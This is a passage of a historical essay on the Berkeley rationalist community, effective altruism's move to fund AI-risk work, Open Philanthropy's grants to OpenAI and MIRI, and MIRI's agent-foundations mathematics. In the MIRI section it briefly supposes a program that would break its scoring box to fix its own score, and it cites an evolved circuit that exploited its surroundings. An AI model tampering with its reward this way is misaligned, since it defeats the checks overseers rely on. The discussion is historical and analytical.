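Around 2013 Yudkowsky turned mainly to fan fiction and Alexander started his own blog. By June 2016 a LessWrong member was suggesting that trying to revive the site was a lost purpose. But a growing number of rationalists were living near one another in Berkeley, California.

The mathematician and writer Sarah Constantin, who lived among the rationalists, published "The Craft Is Not The Community" in 2017. Her title plays on *The Craft and the Community*, Yudkowsky's 2009 essay series on how to build groups that could systematically improve human rationality. Constantin argued that people learn what a group values from what it rewards and punishes, rather than from its slogans. By that test, she argued, the Berkeley community mainly valued tolerance of people who fitted in nowhere else.

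She thought it was doing this well. Members had set up shared houses and begun to organise mutual aid, and they were planning a jointly built block of homes and a centre for children educated outside school. They were doing badly at projects meant for the outside world, so Constantin proposed that rationalists look after one another as a community and try to save the world elsewhere, by the outside world's rules. One reason to separate the two is that friends should still invite someone to dinner if he is bad at his job, but a research institute that keeps him on out of friendship will do worse research.

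Zvi Mowshowitz, a rationalist writer in New York, was alarmed, and wrote that if Constantin was right, "we've lost the mission". In his view, many of the most capable people had left other cities for Berkeley, which weakened the groups they left behind, and the community there now encouraged them to live better instead of doing more. He did not object to the houses or the friendships, but he wanted members to learn at least the basics of rationality and the community to honour people most for trying to save the world.

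Mowshowitz and Constantin mainly disagreed about how the outside world affects a project. Constantin expected its rules to impose a discipline that friends don't impose on one another. Mowshowitz expected them to corrupt the project, because outsiders would promise it more influence if its members cared less about accuracy. He thought people from a community with strict standards would be better able to refuse. Such a community has drawbacks too, and some people in the circle around MIRI and the Center later described severe psychological strain.

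Mowshowitz was relying on Constantin's description, and he admitted that people who lived in Berkeley could judge it better. Raymond Arnold, who was then driving across the country to join them, had formed a different impression on his visits. People there seemed to take it for granted that one might try to save the world, and this had changed his life. But he also wanted members to be able to say that they were only making their home nicer, without anyone hinting that they should do something else. Another commenter said the community was somewhere between a neighbourhood, which takes whoever lives there, and a chess club, which can set a standard. Constantin thought that might have been true in about 2012 but no longer was.

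### A hobby community around a mission

The reading habits Friedman described are closest to drift by interest, though many of those readers had never set out to prevent a catastrophe. What Constantin described in Berkeley partly resembles drift by career, which includes choosing work for the people it involves, but it was mostly a choice of home and friends. Neither case shows reversal. A change in membership explains more of what happened, and Yudkowsky had invited that change by welcoming rationalists who didn't share his cause.

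A hobby community can grow around a mission without replacing it. Suppose an institute has 20 committed people and its blog attracts 1,000 readers, 40 of whom later go to work on the danger. The share of the group working on it falls from 100 per cent to about 6 per cent, while the number triples from 20 to 60. A visitor would mostly meet people talking about cognitive biases or looking for housemates, and might reasonably conclude that the group had abandoned its mission.

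The hobby would harm the mission if it drew away people who would otherwise have worked on it. Mowshowitz feared this, but he named nobody who had stopped working on AI because life in Berkeley was pleasant. The pastime may also have brought people in. An EA Forum contributor writes in *read the sequences* that many people doing valuable work in effective altruism first became interested through the Sequences or the Harry Potter story. This is one member's impression, and it leaves out readers who might have done something useful if they had spent less time online.

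A reader commenting on *Lost Purposes* had warned that an organisation that seems to have lost its purpose may have had a different one from the start. Schools, for example, may exist partly to sort students. The critics of the rationalist community differed about what it was for. The lawyer had hoped it would produce exceptionally successful people, Friedman wanted it to make its members more effective, and Mowshowitz wanted it to save the world. Alexander had come for clarity of mind and found it.

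## 2009 to 2017: how effective altruism came to fund work on AI risk

While rationalists in Berkeley argued about their community's purpose, a movement that had begun with malaria and poverty was becoming a major funder of their original cause. In 2007 Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld started GiveWell to find charities with proven, cost-effective programmes that could expand with more donations. Quillette's *How Effective Altruism Lost Its Way* (2023) recounts how two small Oxford organisations followed. Giving What We Can began in 2009 and helped people find effective charities and commit a substantial part of their income to them. 80,000 Hours, named after the number of hours in a working life, opened in 2011 to study which careers do the most good.

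AI came up at GiveWell in its first year. Karnofsky met people from the circle around Overcoming Bias, including the researcher Carl Shulman and Michael Vassar, who later became president of the Singularity Institute. They told him that reducing existential risk was the most promising way to do good and that AI was a particularly important part of it. They also pointed him to Nick Bostrom's essay "Astronomical Waste".

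### The argument from the size of the future

Bostrom concluded that anyone who wants to maximise total welfare should in practice minimise existential risk. So many people may live in the future that even a tiny cut in the probability of extinction could outweigh a great deal of ordinary charity:

expected lives saved = cut in the probability of extinction × lives that extinction would cost

Nick Beckstead, a philosopher who later worked for Karnofsky, calculated in the comments on GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010) that cutting the risk by one percentage point would save an expected 70 million of the 7 billion people then alive, before counting anyone unborn. He also found it plausible that one person's lifetime of effective donations could cut the risk by one in a billion.

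Suppose a donor gives $500,000 over her career, and bed nets save one life for every $5,000 (a round figure for illustration). If she buys nets, she saves 100 people. If she instead cuts the risk of extinction by one in a billion, she saves 7 expected lives among people now alive, so the nets do about 14 times as much good. But if 10 trillion people will live in the future provided humanity survives, the same cut in risk is worth 10,000 expected lives, or 100 times as many as the nets save.

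Her choice depends on whether she counts people who don't exist yet, and on a probability that nobody can measure. If her donations cut the risk by one in a trillion instead of one in a billion, they save 10 expected lives, and the nets again save more. Another reader of GiveWell's blog asked what would happen if a charity that tried to prevent extinction caused it instead. On the same figures, a donor who raises the risk by one in a billion loses 10,000 expected lives.

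Karnofsky valued future generations and thought that cutting the chance of a planet-wide catastrophe by 1 per cent would justify a lot of spending. But the arguments he heard for existential risk charities bothered him because they would have sounded equally good regardless of the facts about the world, the proposed project or the people running it. He compared giving to these charities to "Pascal's Mugging", a thought experiment in which a stranger promises something so enormous that even a tiny chance of it seems to justify handing over your wallet. He said he would pay to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths if he trusted that figure, but he had no idea what the probability was for the risks these charities worked on.

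Beckstead replied that a voter in a swing state has about a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding a presidential election, yet nobody thinks voters are falling for a Pascal's mugging. He conceded that the comparison was imperfect, because a voter can expect many others to vote too, whereas few people were working on existential risk.

### Karnofsky's critique of the Singularity Institute

Karnofsky already thought in 2010 that AI carried "enormous risks and upsides" and that it was a shame so many people laughed at the subject. But he didn't think the Singularity Institute was a good place to give money. In a conversation that GiveWell (2011) published, he pressed Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a supporter of the institute, on what its research could achieve. Tallinn hoped for tools such as "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut an AI down if it started to behave abnormally.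 Karnofsky thought some of the institute's work was like trying to design Facebook before the internet was in use.

In May 2012 Karnofsky set out his full case on LessWrong. He first asked readers to imagine that the institute had built a superintelligence and had an apparently airtight argument that its goals were friendly. In this scenario, 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked the argument at the institute's request. He still put the chance of disaster above 90 per cent, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them in stages.

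His second objection was that the institute ignored the difference between a tool and an agent. A tool such as Google Maps scores possible routes and shows the best one to the user, who can ignore it. An agent would also drive the route. Karnofsky thought that nearly all software worked as a tool or could easily be set up as one, and that a very powerful tool could help people solve the safety problem before anyone built an agent.

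He also thought there was a more than 90 per cent chance that the distinction between "Friendly" and "Unfriendly" goals would be irrelevant to real systems. For example, specialised programs might change the world beyond recognition first, or making a program intelligent might involve making it helpful. Although he took the danger seriously, he concluded that the institute's theory would most likely have no effect on the risk of extinction, and that if it had any, it would increase the risk.

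Karnofsky was even less impressed with the institute as an organisation. It had few endorsements from relevant experts, set itself hardly any targets that outsiders could judge it by, and had lost $118,803 to theft in 2009, a year when its budget was $541,080. Its staff seemed to spend most of their time on LessWrong posts, rationality training and other things unrelated to its stated goals. He advised donors who cared about existential risk to put their money into a fund and wait for better organisations. Because he already considered the cause promising, his later change of mind was smaller than it can seem.

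Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's new executive director, read a draft of Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* and said its complaints were either correct or ones the institute had not answered clearly in writing. In the comments, he added that when he first phoned the institute's advisers, most said nobody there had ever asked them for advice. Yudkowsky admitted he had known that he lacked the ability to run the organisation.

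Yudkowsky conceded less about tools. He argued that most possible designs for a very powerful AI are deadly, and that calling one a tool doesn't make it much easier to find a safe design. A system administrator in the same discussion had a more practical objection. When he writes a program that reliably gives him the right answer, he lets the program act on it so he doesn't have to be involved. If other people do the same, tools will become agents because agents are more convenient.

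### What changed his mind

GiveWell had announced a project in 2011 to look for giving opportunities of any kind, and this became Open Philanthropy. The Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, supplied most of its money. Open Philanthropy deliberately gave a few individuals' judgement a lot of weight, so Karnofsky's views mattered a great deal. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) said that he had gone from sceptic to advocate, and that his change of mind was a major factor in the organisation's decision to fund work on AI risk.

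He gave his reasons at greater length in *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years*. In 2012 he had assumed that any important subject has experts, so if computer scientists ignored the institute, they probably had good counterarguments they weren't bothering to state. He moved to San Francisco in 2013 and got to know people who worked in machine learning. He gathered that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the danger or afraid of seeming unserious, and didn't necessarily have concrete reasons for dismissing it. In June 2014 he wrote that he was trying to find out whether the experts were justifiably confident or were neglecting something that might need action, and that he leaned towards the second view.

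Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out that summer. Karnofsky had skimmed it beforehand and thought it made much the same case as the institute, only more carefully. He says he would have strongly predicted that AI researchers would ignore or pan it. Instead it attracted a lot of favourable attention, and Stuart Russell, a prominent computer scientist, agreed that there was a real problem in giving machines the right values. Karnofsky had suspected that his argument about tools was the experts' unspoken objection, but none of the researchers whose criticisms he saw used it. Reports from the Future of Life Institute's conference in early 2015 convinced him that the experts had no strong unspoken objection.

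He had also learned more about reinforcement learning, which trains a program by trial and error to take actions that earn a reward. He thought this method might make an agent easier to build than a tool.

Karnofsky still hesitated in 2015 because the evidence that had convinced him might also have convinced other donors, and his money would do less good in a crowded field. Over that year he came to expect powerful AI sooner, and in 2016 he argued that AI risk was an outstanding cause for a philanthropist. He judged it, as Open Philanthropy judged every cause, by how important and neglected it was and how much progress money could buy.

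Karnofsky's change of mind looks much more like persuasion than drift. He had found the subject "fascinating and fun to discuss" in 2007, but he distrusted his liking for it and spent years arguing against the main charity in the field. In 2012 he complained about the lack of expert endorsements, and an expert's agreement later helped persuade him. He had also raised the question of the experts' silence before the book and the conference helped him answer it.

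Karnofsky himself raised the possibility of social influence. He shared a house with Beckstead, who had argued with him on GiveWell's blog in 2010 and by 2016 worked at Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky called his changing social circle a relatively minor factor. He said his other housemates weren't closely involved in the movement and he had little social contact with the rest of it. His account is weak evidence, because people are poor judges of how much their friends have influenced them, but he had resisted the same arguments for years.

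His account is less reassuring about the standards he applied. He had once been pessimistic about any project without feedback loops, meaning repeated chances to try something, see the result and adjust. After studying the history of philanthropy, including a scan of 100 claimed successes, he decided that careful reasoning could sometimes do without them. He also lowered the burden of proof for ideas that sounded strange and had no expert support. These changes may have been sensible, but feedback is also how a funder discovers that a project has drifted from its purpose. *AI extreme risk mitigation philanthropic sector*, a scholarly survey of donors in this field, reports that they get little useful feedback on what works because the feared harms may only come in the future. It also finds their giving unusually focused on technical rather than social issues.

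### Unease in the movement

Many people who had joined the movement because of global poverty were surprised to find AI so prominent. Dylan Matthews, a Vox journalist, had written about people who took highly paid jobs to give to global health charities. In the summer of 2015 he went to EA Global, the movement's conference, at Google. The main panel was Bostrom, Russell, Elon Musk and Nate Soares of MIRI, and most of the people Matthews talked to wanted to discuss AI. He left afraid that a movement able to do great good for poor people and animals was being "nerdsniped by speculative concerns about a technology that didn't exist", as he later put it.

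Nerd-sniping someone means distracting them with a puzzle they can't resist, so Matthews was describing drift caused by intellectual interest. Most effective altruists he knew thought his article was very bad. The organisers also stopped letting journalists report freely from the conference, and Matthews says he caused this change.

Mollie Gleiberman, a researcher at the University of Antwerp, argues that the founders cared about AI risk from the start and only later presented it to the public. She wrote *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of 'doing good'* (2023) and a dissertation on the movement. According to Techdirt's *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch*, the dissertation distinguishes a "public-facing EA" from an inward-looking "core EA". Techdirt, which is hostile to the movement, says its leaders knew existential risk might confuse outsiders, so they chose to recruit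 and raise money through causes such as poverty. It adds that they discussed this openly on forums while the movement was small.

Karnofsky's recollections support part of this. The people who told him about AI in 2007 later became prominent in effective altruism, so the concern is older than the movement's name. But Karnofsky did not share this concern at first. He argued with them on GiveWell's blog in 2010 and on LessWrong in 2012, and Open Philanthropy made AI a priority only after he had changed his mind.

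A donor who read that blog could have followed the dispute from the beginning. Someone who signed a pledge at a student meeting about malaria might never have heard of it, and has more reason to feel misled. But if the founders had cared most about AI all along, her complaint would be that they weren't open about their purpose, not that they drifted from it.

### Thirty million dollars for OpenAI

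In March 2017 Open Philanthropy announced a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, a non-profit research laboratory that had opened in 2015. OpenAI's mission was to build safe AI and spread its benefits as widely as possible, but most of its work at the time went into making AI more capable. By comparison, Open Philanthropy's grant to MIRI that October was $3.75 million over three years, according to its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* (2017).

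When OpenAI launched, its emphasis on distributing AI broadly worried some of the people who feared AI most. Scott Alexander argued in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) that this approach makes sense if AI improves slowly and is easy to control, because then nobody can gain too much power by owning the only AI. But if AI jumps suddenly to superhuman ability, he argued, openness gives the most careless person in the world the chance to build it first. Open Philanthropy had also disagreed with OpenAI about openness, but by 2017 it no longer knew of any clear disagreement between them.

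OpenAI had asked for money for safety research. Open Philanthropy proposed general funding instead, with a board seat for Karnofsky, who would oversee safety and governance work with one other director. Open Philanthropy explained in *OpenAI general support* (2017) that it expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership. It thought that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over events than any group that worked only on safety. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to press for alignment research, analysis of future policy problems and good basic research. He would also be well placed to help safety researchers be heard in industry.

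The announcement ended with a disclosure that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy had judged OpenAI and DeepMind the most important laboratories largely on its technical advisers' views, and it counted existing friendships between its staff and OpenAI's as an advantage. This arrangement supports the suspicion of drift by career more than anything in Karnofsky's account of 2016 does, but it doesn't show that the reasoning was wrong, and Open Philanthropy published the facts itself.

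Within weeks, the rationalist writer Ben Hoffman criticised the grant in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (Hoffman, 2017). He disagreed with people who thought the seat was cheap because $30 million was only 3 per cent of the billion dollars that OpenAI's backers had pledged. He argued that if the money meant little to OpenAI, it must have wanted something else, most obviously public support from the best-known funder of AI safety, so that a year later someone deciding where to work or give would see OpenAI on Open Philanthropy's list and take it for a safety organisation.

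Readers offered other explanations. OpenAI might not yet have received most of the pledged billion, which would make $30 million a lot of money. One reader thought OpenAI didn't need an endorsement because it already had famous founders and all the talent it wanted. Hoffman answered that if the money did help OpenAI grow, that was worse, because OpenAI was increasing the danger. He had argued this in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, where he recalled that the people who first warned about superintelligence had wanted alignment work to come before any rush to make AI more powerful.

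His dilemma is a good one, but the second half depends on whether OpenAI would have grown just as fast without the grant. In a later discussion, *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, one participant said that Sam Altman of OpenAI was happy for Open Philanthropy to join but wouldn't have minded if it declined. That suggests OpenAI didn't badly need the money. The participant also thought it was a mistake to suppose that OpenAI might not have existed without the grant, and the dates support this. Another person replied that critics usually made a more modest claim, such as that OpenAI would have had less money or had to accept worse terms from investors.

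Open Philanthropy had said in advance that it would judge the grant by whether OpenAI had become a significant force for reducing the risk, and whether the partnership was tangibly helping it become one. The participant in the later discussion said that Karnofsky had kept safety and governance on the leadership's agenda, but that it is hard to show what any one director changed. A funder could therefore be unable to tell whether a grant had met its test, even if the test was sensible.

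### Being right about AI

In 2026 Matthews wrote that his 2015 article had been plainly wrong. By then he worked for Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, so he was praising his employer's circle. He recalled meeting Chris Olah, who went on to more or less found a field that studies the inner workings of neural networks; Amanda Askell, who now shapes the personality of Anthropic's Claude models; and Buck Shlegeris, who founded the safety group Redwood Research. They had been open to the idea that AI would matter enormously, while he had dismissed it.

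He traced his mistake to assuming, as Karnofsky once had, that if the danger were real, computer scientists, insurers and banks would already be reacting to it. He now trusts this community's forecasts much more, and says that two of its members, Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford, predicted the events of 2025 very accurately at the end of 2024. Their main error was expecting AI companies to earn less than they did.

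These successes count against the charge that effective altruists had been nerd-sniped, since the technology turned out to matter a great deal. A sceptical reader told Matthews that the community had been right about the pace of AI and that he had been badly wrong, but he saw no strong evidence that the community's work had reduced the danger. Films had spread the idea of murderous machines decades earlier, and companies that want reliable products have their own reasons to study how their models work.

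Defenders pointed to government safety institutes, independent testing groups and training programmes that effective altruists had helped to staff or build, often for lower pay. Another participant objected that these were steps towards safety, and the sceptic had asked whether such steps lead anywhere. One defender thought nobody could yet ask for more, because AI had not been powerful enough to cause a disaster that anyone could have prevented.

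They also argued about whether the movement would have done more good by sticking to malaria nets. One participant said that nets look much worse if AI kills everyone within a few years. Another replied that a net lasts only three years and prevents malaria within that time, but a third pointed out that the usual estimates of its value assume the children it saves will live full lives and earn more for 40 years. The case for nets therefore also relies on a forecast about AI, though a much less demanding one than the case for preventing extinction requires.

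One participant thought the sceptic had overlooked a more serious possibility, that early worry about AI had helped start the race to build it. DeepMind and OpenAI had both received early help from people who feared the technology. The participant hadn't studied this history closely enough to judge, but he thought it was a plausible way for the whole effort to have done more harm than good. Even if it had, he added, safety work might be worth doing now that the race was under way.

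## 2012 to 2020: mathematics at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute

In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI an eighth of what it gave OpenAI. By then MIRI's researchers had spent about four years on mathematics that no AI company used, and many of them loved the subject. If people in either community drifted into choosing problems because they were absorbing, the signs should be easiest to find at MIRI.

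The institute took up mathematics fairly late. According to Open Philanthropy, the institute spent several years mainly explaining the danger from AI and co-hosting a conference, the Singularity Summit. In 2013 it took the name MIRI and made technical research its main work. Yudkowsky still hoped that a small, careful team would build a friendly AI, and such a team would need a theory of what it was building.

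MIRI published its first research agenda in 2014 and called the subject agent foundations, meaning mathematical and philosophical research on ideal reasoning and decision-making. An agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. Textbook theories usually place the agent outside the world it thinks about, like a player looking down at a chessboard. Soares (2018) explains in *2018 Update* that MIRI wanted a theory of agents that are part of their world. Such an agent is smaller than the world it has to understand, has to reason about itself, and may have parts that work against each other.

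### What would stay hard if the task were easier

Nate Soares, who became MIRI's executive director in 2015, explained on MIRI's blog that year how he and his colleagues picked their problems. They asked what they would still be unable to solve "even if the challenge were far simpler". They kept a problem only if people could already do useful mathematics on it and ordinary AI research was unlikely to solve it. It also had to be unsafe to leave to a machine, since it is hard to trust an unreliable reasoner to design a reliable one.

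Soares's main example was a computer the size of Jupiter, connected to robotic factories, whose programmer wants it to make as much diamond as possible. Computing power is no longer scarce in this example, and the goal is much clearer than human values, since diamond is just carbon atoms each bonded to four others. He argued that even without these difficulties, nobody could write the program.

Tasks that come with a score are easier in principle. Imagine an indestructible box that shows pictures, asks questions about them and marks the answers. Given unlimited computing power, a program could treat every possible program up to some length as a guess about how the box works. It would throw out the guesses that conflict with what it has seen, give more weight to the simpler ones that remain, and choose the answers they predict will score best. It never has to look inside a guess, because it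 only needs the predicted score. (If the box were breakable, the best plan would probably be to open it and fix the score.)

The program would receive no score for the amount of diamond in the real world, so it would have to find the carbon atoms in its own model of the world and count their bonds. It would also have to keep doing this correctly after learning that atoms consist of protons, neutrons and electrons. Nobody knew how to write such a program, even for an arbitrarily large computer.

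Soares compared this with the history of chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play it, because each step of a calculation follows necessarily from the one before and no chess move does. In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon explained how a program could play perfectly by searching every line of play. No computer could finish that search, and another 46 years passed before Deep Blue, the machine that beat the world champion. But someone who knew only what Poe knew wasn't ready to write practical chess programs. Soares thought people who wanted to give a machine a goal were still in Poe's position.

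A reader commenting on *MIRI's Approach* asked why researchers couldn't test for safety early, on a population of a hundred childlike AIs, and let the safest designs spread. Soares considered testing essential but insufficient, and cited a 2002 experiment as a warning. The researchers Bird and Layzell had used an evolutionary search to design a circuit that produces a regular oscillation. The search found a design that ignored the capacitors, used the tracks on the board as a radio receiver and amplified a signal from a nearby computer. Testing the design in a simulation without radio waves would not have shown them what could go wrong.

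That is a good reason to want a theory, but it doesn't show that anyone can find one, or that MIRI was looking in the right place. The requirement that people could already do mathematics on a problem also favoured whatever MIRI's staff were good at. Merton would have looked there for trained incapacity. But someone seeking status would be unlikely to insist on problems that the rest of the field ignored.

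Yudkowsky defended the approach in a fictional dialogue, "The Rocket Alignment Problem", which MIRI published in 2018. It takes place in a world that has aeroplanes but no calculus and no theory of gravity. Beth works at an institute where people worry that a rocket pointed at the Moon won't get there. Alfonso thinks the pilot can steer on the way, and can't see why she spends her time on cannonballs. She wants to know how fast a cannon would have to fire a ball for it to circle a perfectly round, airless Earth for ever. She knows that rockets won't be fired from cannons, but she is alarmed that nobody can solve a problem that would be easy for anyone able to land a rocket on the Moon. MIRI made the same comparison without the fiction in *Safety engineering, target selection, and alignment theory*.

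Yudkowsky's character Beth denies that her institute uses mathematics because it is "so neat or so prestigious". She says it lets other people find her mistakes, whereas an engineer with a vague enough design can always reply that his rocket won't go wrong. Yudkowsky clearly knew that critics suspected his own institute of such motives. His analogy is persuasive only if a few simple laws can explain alignment, as they explain the motion of planets. One reader complained that the arguments became much less convincing when applied to AI.

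### How two programs can trust each other

One of the field's best-known results concerns the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get 2 points each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Defecting earns a player one more point whatever the other does, so two selfish players both defect and get 1 point each, when they could have had 2 by cooperating.

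Now suppose the players are computer programs that can read each other's code before choosing. A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself would defect if the other's code had a single extra space. If each program ran the other to see what it would do, neither would ever finish. MIRI's researchers and their collaborators studied a program that cooperates if it can prove from the axioms of arithmetic that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects.

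Suppose two programs of this kind meet. Let A stand for "the first program cooperates", B for "the second program cooperates", and □X for "there is a proof of X". Their rules are then:

A ↔ □B

B ↔ □A

Two outcomes seem to fit these rules. Both programs might find a proof and cooperate, or neither might find one, in which case both defect. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 settles which happens. It applies to any statement X for which the axioms prove "if there is a proof of X, then X is true". In that case, the axioms also prove X itself:

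if the axioms prove (□X → X), then they prove X

Let X be the statement that both programs cooperate. The argument then goes as follows:

1. Suppose there is a proof that both programs cooperate.
2. Then there is a proof that the first cooperates, and a proof that the second does.
3. Because there is a proof that the first cooperates, the second program's rule makes it cooperate. Because there is a proof that the second cooperates, the first program's rule makes it cooperate too.
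4. So if there is a proof that both cooperate, both do cooperate. The axioms can prove this conditional statement, because the first three steps use only the programs' code and basic facts about proofs.
5. By Löb's theorem, the axioms therefore prove that both programs cooperate. Each program finds a proof that the other will cooperate, and so it cooperates.

The programs rely on Löb's theorem, which can be proved as follows. We assume that if X has a proof, then X is true. Logicians can construct a sentence L that amounts to "if L has a proof, then X". If L has a proof, then there is also a proof that L has a proof, because checking a proof is mechanical. Combining the two gives a proof of X, so by our assumption X is true. This shows that if L has a proof, then X is true. That statement is equivalent to L, so we have proved L, and X follows.

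The two programs can have quite different code, as long as both follow the rule. They are also hard to exploit. If the other program always defects, they find no proof that it will cooperate (assuming the axioms are consistent), so they defect too.

MIRI cared about such results because a machine that designs its own successor has to reason about a program much like itself. To establish that anything its successor proves is true, a machine using the same axioms would have to prove "if there is a proof of X, then X is true" for every X. By Löb's theorem, it could then prove every X, including the false ones. MIRI's researchers called this the Löbian obstacle. In 2018 Soares reported that he had stumbled on a solution to the original version of a closely related problem while working on something else.

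The result about cooperation is very far from any real system. The programs see each other's complete code, the payoffs are fixed, and the search for a proof may take an astronomical number of steps. Andrew Critch showed in 2016 that programs that search only for proofs up to a set length can still cooperate if the limit is high enough. But today's AI models are neural networks whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers adjusted in training. Nobody can write their behaviour as a short rule like A ↔ □B, or prove in advance what they will do.

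### Betting on mathematics

Logical induction, which MIRI announced in 2016, deals with uncertainty about mathematics. In ordinary probability theory, an ideal reasoner is certain of everything that follows from its axioms, however long the proof would take. But someone who has to bet on whether a distant digit of π is a 7, without time to calculate it, should put the chance at about 10 per cent, even though the answer is already determined. A machine predicting what another program will do is often in the same position.

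Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI found a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that works like a betting market. Each statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement turns out to be true, and the share's price is the probability the method assigns to the statement. The traders are all the trading strategies that a computer could run reasonably quickly. As another program slowly works through proofs and settles the bets, the method sets prices so that no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

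Suppose shares in "this digit is a 7" kept selling at 50 cents. A trader with a simple strategy could sell a share for every new digit, pay out on about a tenth of them and keep getting richer. The method doesn't allow this, so the price has to move towards 10 cents, unless some quick strategy can predict the digits better than that. Prices can therefore reflect a pattern long before anyone has proved the individual statements in it.

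The method is much too slow for practical use, and its guarantees concern the long run, with no useful limit on how long the prices take to become good. Soares considered it an interesting hint about how people can sensibly say "probably" in mathematics, but not a full answer. Anna Salamon, by then on MIRI's board, wrote that it contained "only a moderate amount of math and no practical engineering at all". Yet she says MIRI "tried paranoidly" to make sure it wasn't dangerous before releasing it.

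Salamon said that most of MIRI's efforts would have struck her as inane without the idea of "deconfusion", Soares's name for learning to think about a topic without accidentally talking nonsense. When Soares was ten, he couldn't see how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, and the best mathematicians of 1700 were no less confused. By 20 he understood it, because later mathematicians had worked out better concepts that he could learn. He thought that people were still as confused about words such as "optimization" as those earlier mathematicians had been about infinity, and that they couldn't safely aim a powerful machine at a goal until somebody had cleared up the confusion.

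He acknowledged that it was hard to tell whether this was working. He wrote that outsiders would probably find MIRI's newer work of only academic interest, and that people mostly had to judge progress by abstract arguments, with little help from demonstrations. If a group in that position starts choosing problems because it likes them, there is little to correct it.

### Open Philanthropy's review

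In 2016, Open Philanthropy tried to provide an outside check on MIRI's research. MIRI sent five papers or results from the previous 18 months it considered particularly noteworthy. Four concerned uncertainty about mathematics, including logical induction, which was still unpublished. The fifth, by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, concerned programs that reason about programs like themselves.

Open Philanthropy asked four technical advisers, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Chris Olah and Dario Amodei, to judge the first four papers. Two advisers read each paper in detail. Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. MIRI wanted to keep logical induction confidential at the time, so only Christiano and Daniel Dewey, a programme officer at Open Philanthropy, reviewed it. MIRI first presented it to them in person. Dewey spent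 about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda, and the advisers and staff then met for a whole day.

Most reviewers found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive, apart from the paper by Fallenstein and Kumar. Open Philanthropy compared the whole output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce unsupervised in one to three years. The advisers generally didn't think solving the problems MIRI was working on would be crucial to reducing the danger from AI. They agreed most strongly that the work was unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning, the training of large neural networks.

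This last judgement has held up well. Deep learning has since produced the most capable systems, and even Richard Ngo, who defends MIRI's mathematics, concedes in *What just happened?* that people have come much closer to general AI without learning anything fundamentally new about intelligence.

The verdict on quality is less certain. Open Philanthropy asked for a selection that favoured newer staff because it wanted to know whether further hires would be worth funding. It also avoided older work that might have involved Christiano, who had collaborated with MIRI, to prevent a conflict of interest. These choices were reasonable, but they may have excluded some of the best work. Ngo says a logic professor told him that a 2013 paper by Christiano and others, on how a system can reason about its own truth, was groundbreaking and should be in every logic textbook.

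MIRI had predicted that, even if it had made real progress, the reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without far more discussion than they had time for. If that was right, their disappointment was weak evidence of failure, but MIRI was also asking donors to trust it on work that hardly any independent expert could check. Christiano had thought about the problem longer than the other advisers and was the most optimistic about MIRI's work. Open Philanthropy took this as a sign that he might understand something the others had missed.

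Open Philanthropy had considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more researchers. It instead gave $500,000 for one year, which MIRI (2016) announced as its largest grant so far. Open Philanthropy wanted to recognise MIRI's early work on giving machines the right values, to support an unusual point of view, and to provide some funding in case it had misjudged the research. Part of the money was a "participation grant" for the time MIRI's senior staff had spent on the review.

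Open Philanthropy warned that it was unlikely to keep renewing its support after two or three years without a stronger case for the research. But only a year later it committed the $3.75 million, mainly because a machine learning researcher regarded as outstanding in the field had reviewed logical induction very positively. Open Philanthropy said that most of its advisers' opinions still left it sceptical, but it now found it much more plausible that the research might be extremely valuable. In February 2019 it added $2,652,500 over two years, according to its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* (2019). A single enthusiastic review can easily outweigh other doubts when a funder doesn't trust its own judgement of the work.

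Ngo thinks Open Philanthropy should have given MIRI far more money. He argues that MIRI had seen the danger from AI years before anyone respectable, that this was strong evidence it understood the subject, and that Open Philanthropy based the size of its grants on conventional prestige. He points out that the Future of Life Institute had received twice as much the year before, and that a university centre under Stuart Russell received about ten times as much around the same time. Dewey argued in 2017 that MIRI's approach had little support among AI researchers and so wouldn't draw many people into the field. Ngo saw this as deference to people who didn't yet take the danger seriously.

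That complaint doesn't fit the 2016 review very well, since the four advisers took the danger seriously but disagreed with MIRI about what to do. In 2016, MIRI also had a much better record of foreseeing the problem than of solving it.

### An extremely fun field

The paper on cooperating programs credits its main result to an early contributor to agent foundations who, in a 2026 discussion with Ngo, doubted that the field had much connection with aligning the AI systems now being developed. The contributor called it "only" an "extremely fun" field of mathematics and philosophy, and left it to others to decide whether it deserved money or prestige. People who have put years into a subject seldom volunteer this, so the admission deserves some weight. It shows that at least one person did the work largely for pleasure.

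It isn't good evidence about everyone else, though. A research associate from the years when MIRI was still the Singularity Institute recalled joining in the hope of doing mathematics about decisions. The associate found less of it than expected, along with an overwhelming number of emails about saving the world, and left the programme later that year. An institute that cared mostly about puzzles should have suited this person better.

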